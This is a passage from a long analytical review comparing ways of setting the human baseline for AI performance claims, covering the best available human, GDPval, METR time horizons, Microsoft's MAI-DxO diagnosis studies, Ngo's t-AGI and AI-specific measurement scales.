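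This is a good objection to the specialist claim, but it doesn't refute the one-person claim, because a model that sometimes miscounts can still have a higher average than any human. The example is also from 2025, and by November 2026 Mollick wrote that the gaps in AI's abilities were no longer about simple errors. Hassabis's wording is milder here than in his definition of AGI, since a PhD-level physicist is far short of Einstein.

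### Saying which human

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that "better than a human" can't be scored until someone has fixed "which human, at what". The median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert and the whole human population all give different thresholds. The paper makes this one of five criteria for judging definitions of AGI. The others are whether a test could settle the matter, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it takes a position on autonomy, and whether the rule stays the same over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict and who can declare success.

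Aguilera Briones then tries out a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This is a reconstruction of a common line of reasoning and not a summary of Chen and colleagues. The verdict depends on the kind of definition:

| Kind of definition | What counts | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
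| Economic | Replacing human workers | Undecided without labour evidence |
| Capability levels | Depth and breadth on a graded scale | No |
| Psychometric | The full mental profile of a well-educated adult | No |
| Skill acquisition | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | No |

The performance and psychometric definitions can use the same human and still set different tests. A performance definition requires the AI to beat a well-educated adult on selected tasks. The psychometric definition, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, requires it to match that adult across the full range of cognitive abilities, including long-term memory. The adult in this definition is explicitly not an aggregate of all educated people. Someone who says only that an AI is "better than a well-educated adult" can therefore be relying on the easier test while the listener assumes the harder one.

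No one has independently tested the framework. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the test claim and did the scoring alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of the verdicts may already be out of date. The verdict on skill acquisition relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and AI has since passed the human baseline on that test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

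Chen and colleagues would do well on the autonomy criterion. They say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They are less precise about which human to compare AI with. They specify an individual instead of a composite, but they count people with very different abilities as clear cases and deliberately set no exact threshold. Two careful judges could therefore disagree about a borderline system and have no agreed way to settle the matter.

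The announcements that followed the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were even harder to assess. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI has elsewhere described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and an expert quoted by Information Age asked in response, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

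Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and by that standard he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His standard is lower than matching the best person at each task, but no individual would meet it either, since nobody is as good as most lawyers at law, most physicians at medicine and most experts in most other fields.

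## The case for the person who would otherwise do the work

Mollick's definition of AGI compares an AI with most human experts. But in *The Best Available Human Standard* (One Useful Thing, 2023), he suggests deciding whether to use an AI on a particular problem by asking whether the best AI someone can get at that time and place would solve it better than the best human who is actually able to help.

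This baseline is nearly the same as the available-human baseline. The two differ only when the best available person doesn't do the work, as when a busy law firm gives a contract to a trainee.

### A specialist, a generalist or nobody

Mollick teaches entrepreneurship, and his first example is a co-founder. About a third of Americans had thought of a startup idea in the previous five years, he writes, but few acted on it. An experienced co-founder would help many of them, but such people are hard to find and the wrong one can damage the company. Mollick spent 20 minutes with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and got ten business ideas, a pitch and a clickable mock-up of a website for teachers. He also had the model play a high school teacher and criticise the site. He expected good mentors, coders or co-founders to do better. But many people with an idea for a company don't know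 any, so for them working with the AI only has to be better than working alone.

Mollick's other example is a coach who leads a team through a review of a finished project. He cites a meta-analysis in which regular reviews improved team performance by up to 25%, but many teams hold them rarely or only after something has gone wrong. He admits that he has only "hints and intuitions" that AI meets his standard in either role.

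The human in the comparison can thus be a specialist, a generalist or nobody. A patient in a large city hospital may have a cardiologist down the corridor, while a patient in a small town has a family doctor and someone far from any clinic has no doctor at all. If A is the set of people who could help in a given situation, the baseline for task t is:

Best available human = the maximum of s(p, t) over the people p in A

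The best-per-task baseline uses the same maximum with everyone in A, so the best available human can never score higher than that.

If nobody is available to do the work, A is empty and the formula gives no answer. The fair comparison is then with what would happen if nobody helped. Setting the human score to zero would make almost any AI look useful, and people without help don't always do badly. Many illnesses clear up untreated, and bad advice can be worse than none. Mollick wrote of education, health care and mental health that "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody", but he didn't think the AI of 2023 could do any of the three well or safely.

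Someone with nobody to ask also has nobody to check the AI's answer. In remarks MIT Sloan published, Mollick says people should still check the output of an AI that meets the standard, because everyone tends to "fall asleep at the wheel" once a model is good enough. A company can have a colleague check the output, but someone without a doctor can't easily tell a good diagnosis from a bad one.

The standard also depends on which AI is available. In 2023 GPT-4 was free in about 169 countries through Microsoft's search engine, so Mollick could write that an investment bank and a child in Uganda had the same AI. Access now depends more on money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, far more than most people could pay.

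### GDPval and the person in the job

A company considering AI for a task usually has someone doing it already. OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval around that person. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, favoring mostly digital occupations that account for a large share of their sector's wages.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, and a few take weeks. Other people from the same occupation then compare the AI's version with the professional's without being told which is which.

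The published results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 did best among seven models, and the judges rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's.

Because the 47.6% includes ties, two equally good workers would each score above 50%. If one comparison in ten were a tie, for example, each would win 45% and tie 10%, for a score of 55%. The AI was therefore a little further from equality than 47.6% suggests. The judgements were also noisy, since human judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some judges could probably guess which version came from an AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

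GDPval compares models with professionals working only in their own occupations, so its human standard is a composite of specialists, like the three 80s in the invented table. These professionals are experienced, but they may be well below the best in their occupations. At a firm that employs such people, they are the ones who would otherwise do the work. A shop owner who does the accounts at night is a much weaker bookkeeper than a professional, so a model that loses most of its GDPval comparisons could still do the accounts better than the owner.

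GDPval simplifies the work in a way that probably helps the AI. Each request contains all the context, whereas at work people often have to find out what to do first. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people. When they gave a model less context, it did worse.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, made the same criticism when it released a rival test, GDPx, in November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which the model joins a mock private equity deal and has to search about 2,000 files for the facts, much as a junior associate would. The best model completed 12% of the work across eleven fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The 12% is a pass rate, so it doesn't show how a junior associate would have done in the same eight hours.

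OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This comparison between models doesn't show how often either one beats a professional.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work and judged them by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. None met it, including the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is a demanding baseline, because employees know both the organisation and the field.

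### Contractors and maintainers

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has measured how much such inside knowledge can matter in software work. It rates tasks by how long people take to complete them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a large set of tasks and then looked for the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. They call this the AI's 50% time horizon and estimate it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

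Chance of success = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

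The horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Since h is an amount of human time, it depends on whose time METR measures. The people in the study were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were new to each task.

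Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers with outside contractors on five real problems in software that METR uses internally. The maintainers fixed the problems as part of their normal work, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one problem, the maintainer needed 5 minutes and the contractor 81, and both fixes were good enough to use as they were. On another, the maintainer needed 20 minutes, while the contractor took 113 and produced a fix that still needed changes.

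The three AI models in the experiment did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. An AI with a two-hour horizon should therefore have an even chance at a repair that takes a newcomer two hours. The same repair would take a maintainer only about 7 to 24 minutes, so a successful repair by the AI would save far less human time at a company whose maintainer is free than at one that would otherwise hire a freelancer.

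Five problems are a small sample, and the models date from 2024. But METR now gives the same advice about its whole test. It says to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

The difference between newcomers and insiders may explain part of a recent dispute. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's figures greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks inside companies. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If those times are for someone who already knows OpenAI's code, a contractor new to it might need 5 to 18 times as long, or 10 to 72 hours. The same AI could then look excellent compared with a newcomer even if it looks mediocre compared with an insider.

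This calculation is rough because the multiplier comes from METR's five repairs. Real work is also messier than a test, and Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that take people the same amount of time.

Newcomers differ from each other too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could become 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded, and taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor changes every model's horizon by the same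 proportion, which doesn't affect the growth rate.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people in the study, using the same method as for AI, and got about an hour and a half. They think this is too low. The payment scheme encouraged people to give up early on a task and move to one where they expected to earn more, so many failures had little to do with ability.

Long tasks have made the human baseline harder to measure. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The next update came in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results on skills that matter for AI research.

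Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. AI did less well on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The staff who judged them would otherwise design such tests themselves, so the AI did worse on this task than the available human.

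### Generalist physicians and MAI-DxO

In medicine the available human is often a generalist, because many patients see one before seeing a specialist. Microsoft compared its diagnostic AI with generalists in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), using a test built from 304 cases in the New England Journal of Medicine, which chooses cases that are difficult and instructive. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to very rare disorders.

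The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request. If the file doesn't contain a test result, the model makes up a plausible one. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, and participants could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. Visits and tests have prices, so ordering every scan is expensive.

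Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors, each with a different job. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, and the others choose tests, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, object to wasteful spending and check for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without these roles, suspected an antibiotic, ordered brain tests and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer and got the diagnosis right for $795.

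Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly on average, and the best of them 41%. In its most accurate setting, the AI system MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% correctly but spent $7,184 per case, more than twice the physicians' $2,963. In a cheaper setting, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly for about $2,400 per case.

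The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI systems' main scores cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

Nori and colleagues attribute the result to how doctors divide up their work. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so a doctor chooses between the breadth of a generalist and the depth of a specialist. In their view, the leading language models combine the two, and no single doctor can realistically be expected to master the full range of these cases. They call the AI's performance "superhuman", which is true compared with generalists who worked alone on unusually hard cases, but the test gave them a job that no individual doctor is trained to do.

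Real doctors also look things up and refer patients. Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from search engines, language models and other online sources, partly because the cases and their answers are online. They acknowledge that doctors normally use guidelines, textbooks and colleagues. A family doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would send the patient to an oncologist and wouldn't be expected to make the final diagnosis. The person who would otherwise do the work is therefore a generalist who can consult reference books and specialists, which the generalists in the study could not do.

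The cases included no healthy patients and no harmless complaints, so the study couldn't measure how often the AI would find a disease that wasn't there. That error rate matters a great deal to a family doctor who spends much of the day reassuring people.

### With reference works

In October 2026 Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science* and this time let physicians use reference works. MAI-DxO, now running on GPT-5, diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Generalist physicians got 36.1% right with reference works and 22% without them.

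Letting the physicians look things up raised their score by about 14 points and cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. The critics were right that the ban had held the physicians back, but lifting it closed less than a quarter of the gap.

The new version also has 325 cases that are more typical, from patients admitted to hospital from an emergency department. The AI got 80.3% of these right and the physicians 46.8%, though the physicians could use reference works here too. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the AI's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians'.

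These cases still don't represent everyone who comes to an emergency department. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that the selection includes only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excludes those who went straight to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed 71 records from the collection and corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records have a similar error rate, the scoring marked some correct answers wrong for both the AI and the physicians.

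Reference works answer only half of the criticism, because doctors can also refer. We can work out how good referral would have to be to match the AI. Suppose that it never spoils a correct diagnosis and that it rescues a share r of the cases that generalists get wrong. On the journal cases, the two are equal when:

36.1 + 63.9 × r = 83.2

This gives an r of about 0.74, so specialists would have to rescue about three-quarters of the missed cases. On the emergency cases they would have to rescue 63%.

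A large teaching hospital might manage that. Every journal case has a published diagnosis, so somebody eventually worked it out, presumably in more than the 12 minutes per case that physicians in the 2025 study averaged. Where there are no specialists, r is close to zero and the alternative to the AI is the generalist at 36%. Nori and colleagues also see the most promise for clinicians in remote and poorly equipped places.

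A direct comparison with specialists would need a different design. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists because the cases cover so many fields, and a cardiologist may not be much help with a rare skin disease. Researchers could sort the cases by field and give each case to a doctor from that field, as SciPredict did with scientists. The AI would then be compared with the doctor whom a patient with good access to care would see.

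Studies also test different parts of a doctor's work. Google's medical AI, AMIE, has worked on cases from the same journal, but it received a summary of each and listed ten possible diagnoses, as Nori and colleagues explain. A separate AMIE study assessed the quality of its conversation, including empathy. The available doctor has to do all of this in one appointment.

The doctor may also know the patient. In Microsoft's test, the physician and the AI start from the same few sentences, and another AI supplies further details from existing records. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) notes that real care also depends on talking to patients and on details that prepared files leave out. A family doctor of 20 years already has some of those details, much as a maintainer knows the code, but in the test every physician starts without them, like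 a contractor new to the code.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the AI directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians. The study will better test the AI against an available doctor, though Boston has far more specialists to refer patients to than most places.

### Place and price

Beating the available human isn't always necessary for an AI to be worth using. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model first, checks the result and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. Let H be the hours the professional needs for the task, R the hours needed to check the AI's attempt, and w the share of attempts that are acceptable. For a single attempt, ignoring the price of the AI, the professional spends R + (1 − w) × H hours on average. This is less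 than H whenever:

w > R / H

A GDPval task takes about seven hours. If checking takes one hour, the AI saves time as long as more than one attempt in seven is acceptable. It could therefore lose most of its comparisons with the professional and still be useful to them. This is true only if the professional notices bad work, and Mollick's warning about sleeping at the wheel is that they may not.

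The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget with which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

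These figures depend on wages as well as on the AI. At $75 an hour, the same human work would cost about half as much, and any model with a horizon above zero would have a shorter one even if its performance stayed the same. In fact, the contestants are unpaid volunteers.

For someone deciding whether to use an AI, this dependence on circumstances is an advantage, because the decision depends on them too. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which of two AI systems is better. Take two invented AIs that both average 65 across law and medicine, one even and one uneven. One town has only the lawyer from the earlier table, who scores 80 in law and 30 in medicine. Another has only the physician, whose scores are the reverse. The last two columns show how much each AI adds to what the town can already do, averaged over the two fields:

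| | Law | Medicine | Gain in the lawyer's town | Gain in the physician's town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even AI | 65 | 65 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Uneven AI | 90 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The lawyer's town should choose the even AI, which adds 35 points in medicine, and the physician's town should choose the uneven one, which adds 60 points in law. No general ranking of the two systems can be right for both towns.

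The available human also changes over time. Nori and colleagues banned language models to measure the physicians' own ability, but a patient's actual doctor can consult one. The AI may then be competing with a doctor who uses a similar AI, which is the same problem AgentDS had with its data science teams.

A defender of the standard could reply that we can still rank systems if we first agree on a list of situations and how much each one counts. GDPval does something similar by selecting occupations by their share of US wages. This makes sense for studying the American economy, but it gives most weight to work that people already pay for. If the list also counted people who have no doctor or lawyer, it would include many more situations in which no human is available, and a different AI might well rank first.

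## The case for teams, or for no human yardstick

Some critics would compare AI with groups of people, because they think nearly all human thinking relies on other people's knowledge, as when a family doctor sends a patient to an oncologist. Others would stop measuring AI against people altogether.

### Intelligence as a group achievement

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that an AI shows little by beating one person at essays, exams or diagnosis. They write that no scientist works alone, and that a physicist depends on shared methods, peer review, institutions and a language that people have refined over thousands of years.

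Some argue that groups can outperform even their best member when people bring different perspectives and coordinate well. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) cites a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, in which a group's performance had almost no correlation with its members' average IQ. Groups did better when members took turns speaking more evenly and were better at reading each other. If this is right, we can't work out a team's score from its members' scores, which is what the best-per-task baseline is meant to do.

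AI researchers seldom test groups. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the underlying assumption "ontological individualism", the idea that intelligence belongs to an individual person or model. It notes that Bostrom is a partial exception because he compares machines with humanity's combined intellect as well as with single people.

The claim about human achievement is convincing, but individual comparisons still have some value. A person's exam score already reflects the benefits of language, schooling and other people's discoveries, and a language model also learned from what many people wrote. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger would answer that this written record is narrow, since about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's 7,000 or more languages.

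It is no longer safe to generalise, as some do, that AI systems work in isolation and don't cooperate. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that divide up work, coordinate and follow routines, though without human trust or moral responsibility. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that such groups will solve problems no single agent could, much as a research institute can do work that no polymath could. A fair comparison may therefore be between a team of people and a team of AIs.

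Nobody knows how much AIs gain from teamwork. *From AGI to ASI* treats it as an open question whether copies of one model do better together, even with different instructions. Copies may share blind spots, while a lawyer and a physician usually don't. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), Petter Holme says it "sounds hollow" to argue that AI agents will become collectively intelligent because humans did.

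### Ngo's time and number of people

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scheme for specifying how many people an AI has to beat and how long they get. A system counts as a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get only time t for each task. Here t is a length of time, although it stood for a task in the earlier formulas.

A 1-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia. A 1-hour AGI would have to sit exams and diagnose patients, and a 1-month AGI would have to found a startup or make scientific discoveries. The time limit applies only to the humans, and Ngo leaves open how long the AI runs and in how many copies.

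For stronger systems, Ngo adds a number of people, n. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo everyone alive working together for a year.

The second definition is stricter even for a group of one, because it replaces "most experts" with "any group". A single exceptional person could keep a 1-hour AGI from being a (1 hour, 1)-AGI. Both definitions are also stricter than METR's time horizon, which requires an AI to succeed at a task half the time but not to outperform an expert.

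To see how the scheme works, take the invented table of three fields and suppose that the scores show what each person can do in an hour. One group has to answer all the questions, and it always passes each question to its strongest member. The best possible groups are then:

| Group size | Best group | Law | Medicine | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generalist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
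| 2 | Lawyer and physician | 80 | 80 | 30 | 63 |
| 3 | All three specialists | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Any other pair of specialists would also average 63. The AI scores 65 in every field, so on average it beats any one person and any pair but loses to the three specialists together. On this reading it is a (1 hour, 2)-AGI but not a (1 hour, 3)-AGI. A group of one gives the one-person baseline, and in this example a group of three reaches the best-per-task baseline. Reaching that baseline on a test with 57 subjects, like MMLU, might take a much larger group.

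Ngo's wording also allows a stricter reading, in which we can choose a different group for each task. The AI then loses even if each group is a single person, because the lawyer beats it at law. A comparison with a given number of people is therefore ambiguous unless we also say whether the same people do every task.

The time limit also leaves out a person's years of training. One reader objected that the physicist Ed Witten could answer in a second some string theory questions that were far beyond any AI of the time. Ngo replied that someone would have to cherry-pick such questions, since most human knowledge is on the internet, but he was unsure about this.

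### The cost of working together

Another reader asked Ngo how anyone could measure superintelligence his way, given that eight billion people can't collaborate on a task for a year. Small teams have a milder version of this problem. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* argues that a group is efficient only if it gains more from specialisation, diversity, parallel work and checking than it loses in passing information around. The argument is about groups that include AI agents, but it applies equally well to people.

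A composite score leaves these losses out. Suppose that the three specialists send each question to the right colleague with probability q, and otherwise to one who scores 30. Their expected score is:

30 + 50 × q

The specialists need to give more than 70% of the questions to the right person to beat the AI's score of 65. If they hand out questions at random, the share that reaches the right person, q, is one-third and they score about 47. That is no better than one specialist working alone and slightly worse than the generalist.

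Meetings take time too. Imagine that n people each have 40 hours for a project and must spend one hour with every colleague. The hours left for the work itself are:

n × (40 − (n − 1))

One person has 40 hours. Twenty people have 420 hours instead of 800, and 41 people have none. Real organisations avoid the worst of this loss with managers and departments, and a large group can always leave some members out of the work. But beyond a certain size, extra people stop making the group harder to beat, so Ngo's eight billion may be a much lower bar than it sounds.

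Members can also fill gaps in each other's knowledge, so a team can score above or below the best-per-task baseline. Only tests of real expert teams can show which effect is larger.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the human standard in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) because they think human intelligence isn't general. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots.

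Goldfeder and colleagues reject the argument that human intelligence is general because people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to chess. They argue that humans are bad at chess, and that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player of all time, is just much less bad than the rest. Computers play far better than he does, and programs that can do so are no longer particularly hard to write.

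Hassabis and Musk objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each, so people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Both claims could be true, since the first is about an idealised brain.

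The paper proposes a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. It doesn't need to have all these skills at once. The measure is how fast it learns new skills, because a list of separate skills to test would never end.

François Chollet made a similar proposal in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can game human intelligence tests by working out the solutions and programming them in, so tests of flexibility should focus on the ability to acquire new skills. But Chollet wanted to compare that ability with human intelligence, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues say human baselines are useful mainly in early development.

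Goldfeder and colleagues support specialisation with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. This support is weaker than it looks, because the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Useful tasks often have a lot in common, and they accept that learning several related tasks together can help. The theorem can't settle whether a broad system does worse than a narrow one on such tasks, so this needs to be tested.

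The definition of SAI also compares AI with humans. An SAI must be able to "exceed humans" at any human task, which most naturally means exceeding the best human at each. This is the same as the best-per-task baseline, except that the AI is given time to learn each task.

Measuring how fast an AI learns also requires a target score. Suppose one AI reaches a score of 60 at a new game in an hour but never gets past 70, while another takes five hours to reach 60 and twenty to reach 90. The first learns faster if the target is 60, but only the second can reach a target of 90. Someone has to pick the target, and a human score is the obvious choice.

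Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify which tasks are useful either. They mention economic value and agreement in society as possible criteria but leave the choice to others because their argument doesn't depend on it. The choice would affect a ranking of actual systems, though, since one AI may learn accounting quickly and another chemistry.

Chen and colleagues would dispute the measure itself, because they give no extra credit for learning quickly. Whether learning speed should count depends on what the score is for. A company whose work changes every month has good reason to care about it, but a patient mostly wants the right diagnosis.

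### Tests designed for people

In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare giving a language model a psychological test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Psychologists design a test for a particular population. They write questions that should reflect a trait, give them to a sample of people and check that the answers vary together as the theory predicts. A simple model of the answer to question i is:

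Answerᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's level of the trait, and λᵢ, the "loading", is how strongly the answer depends on it. αᵢ is that question's baseline, and εᵢ is noise. A test has "measurement invariance" if people with the same ξ have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores in two groups may mean different things.

Sühr and colleagues compared people's and GPT-4's answers to a personality questionnaire. One item asks whether you are inventive and find clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%.

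This is one model from 2023, and the calculation treats its repeated answers as if they came from a population, which Sühr and colleagues admit is disputable. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) used 50 models and 45 human questionnaires. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models, so their answers follow a pattern, but that pattern need not correspond to any human trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite.

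Unlike personality questionnaires, tests of ability have right answers, so most human baselines can still be used to compare results despite the objection. The objection is stronger against conclusions about tasks that weren't on the test. People who pass a bar exam can usually be trusted not to invent court cases, but a language model may do well on the exam and still invent them. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by an AI.

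They also object to treating an average score as a measure of general intelligence. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law can raise a model's overall score even if the model gets worse at chemistry. They still think benchmarks are useful for ranking models, especially models trained on the same data. But a person and a model have learned from very different things, so the one that scores higher on one task may score lower on another.

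Human tests can also underrate AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading human traits into a model's output, but equally against dismissing an ability because the model shows it in an unfamiliar way. Test conditions can also be unequal, such as when people get instructions and practice but the model gets neither.

*Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* recommends adaptive testing, in which evaluators estimate the properties of each question and choose questions to suit the model. This method comes from human testing. Sühr and colleagues also want to use such methods, provided that researchers validate the resulting tests on models, so the two papers seem to disagree less than the title suggests.

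### Scores that a regulator can read

A regulator who learns that a model scored 4.2 on a scale made only for AI can't tell from that whether it could replace an accountant or help someone build a weapon. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes comparisons with people as critical for this reason. Policymakers and the public know roughly what humans can and can't do, which helps them judge what AI might automate and what risks it poses.

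Designing a useful scale without people is surprisingly hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, and estimate a model's ability on each without reference to other models. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Separate scores explain a model's failures better than one average score does.

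Yet Zhou and colleagues base the levels on people, setting each one by how large a random group must be before it almost always includes someone who can answer the question. The group has 10 people at level 1 and 100,000 at level 5. Its members don't confer, so the scale measures how rare an ability is, not teamwork.

Romero and colleagues make the human reference explicit. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, then:

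Level = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. The base is estimated from data instead of assumed to be 10, so that a level means the same thing on different scales. A regulator could then convert a model's level into the share of people who can do the same, without choosing between an "average person" and an "expert" as the benchmark.

Finding p is difficult. Romero and colleagues complain that most human baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as students or crowd workers. They start from tests such as PISA, an international school assessment, and ask a language model to estimate how the world's population would have scored, allowing for age, schooling, language and what people forget after they leave school. They could check these estimates against real results for parts of their samples, but nobody has given the questions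 to a random sample of the world's population.

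## How far human specialists and generalists differ

The gap between the one-person baseline and the best-per-task baseline depends on how much less people know outside their own fields. The specialists in the invented table score 80 in their own field and 30 in the others. On hard science questions, real specialists have scored from about 30 to more than 50 points lower outside their fields.

### Why people specialise

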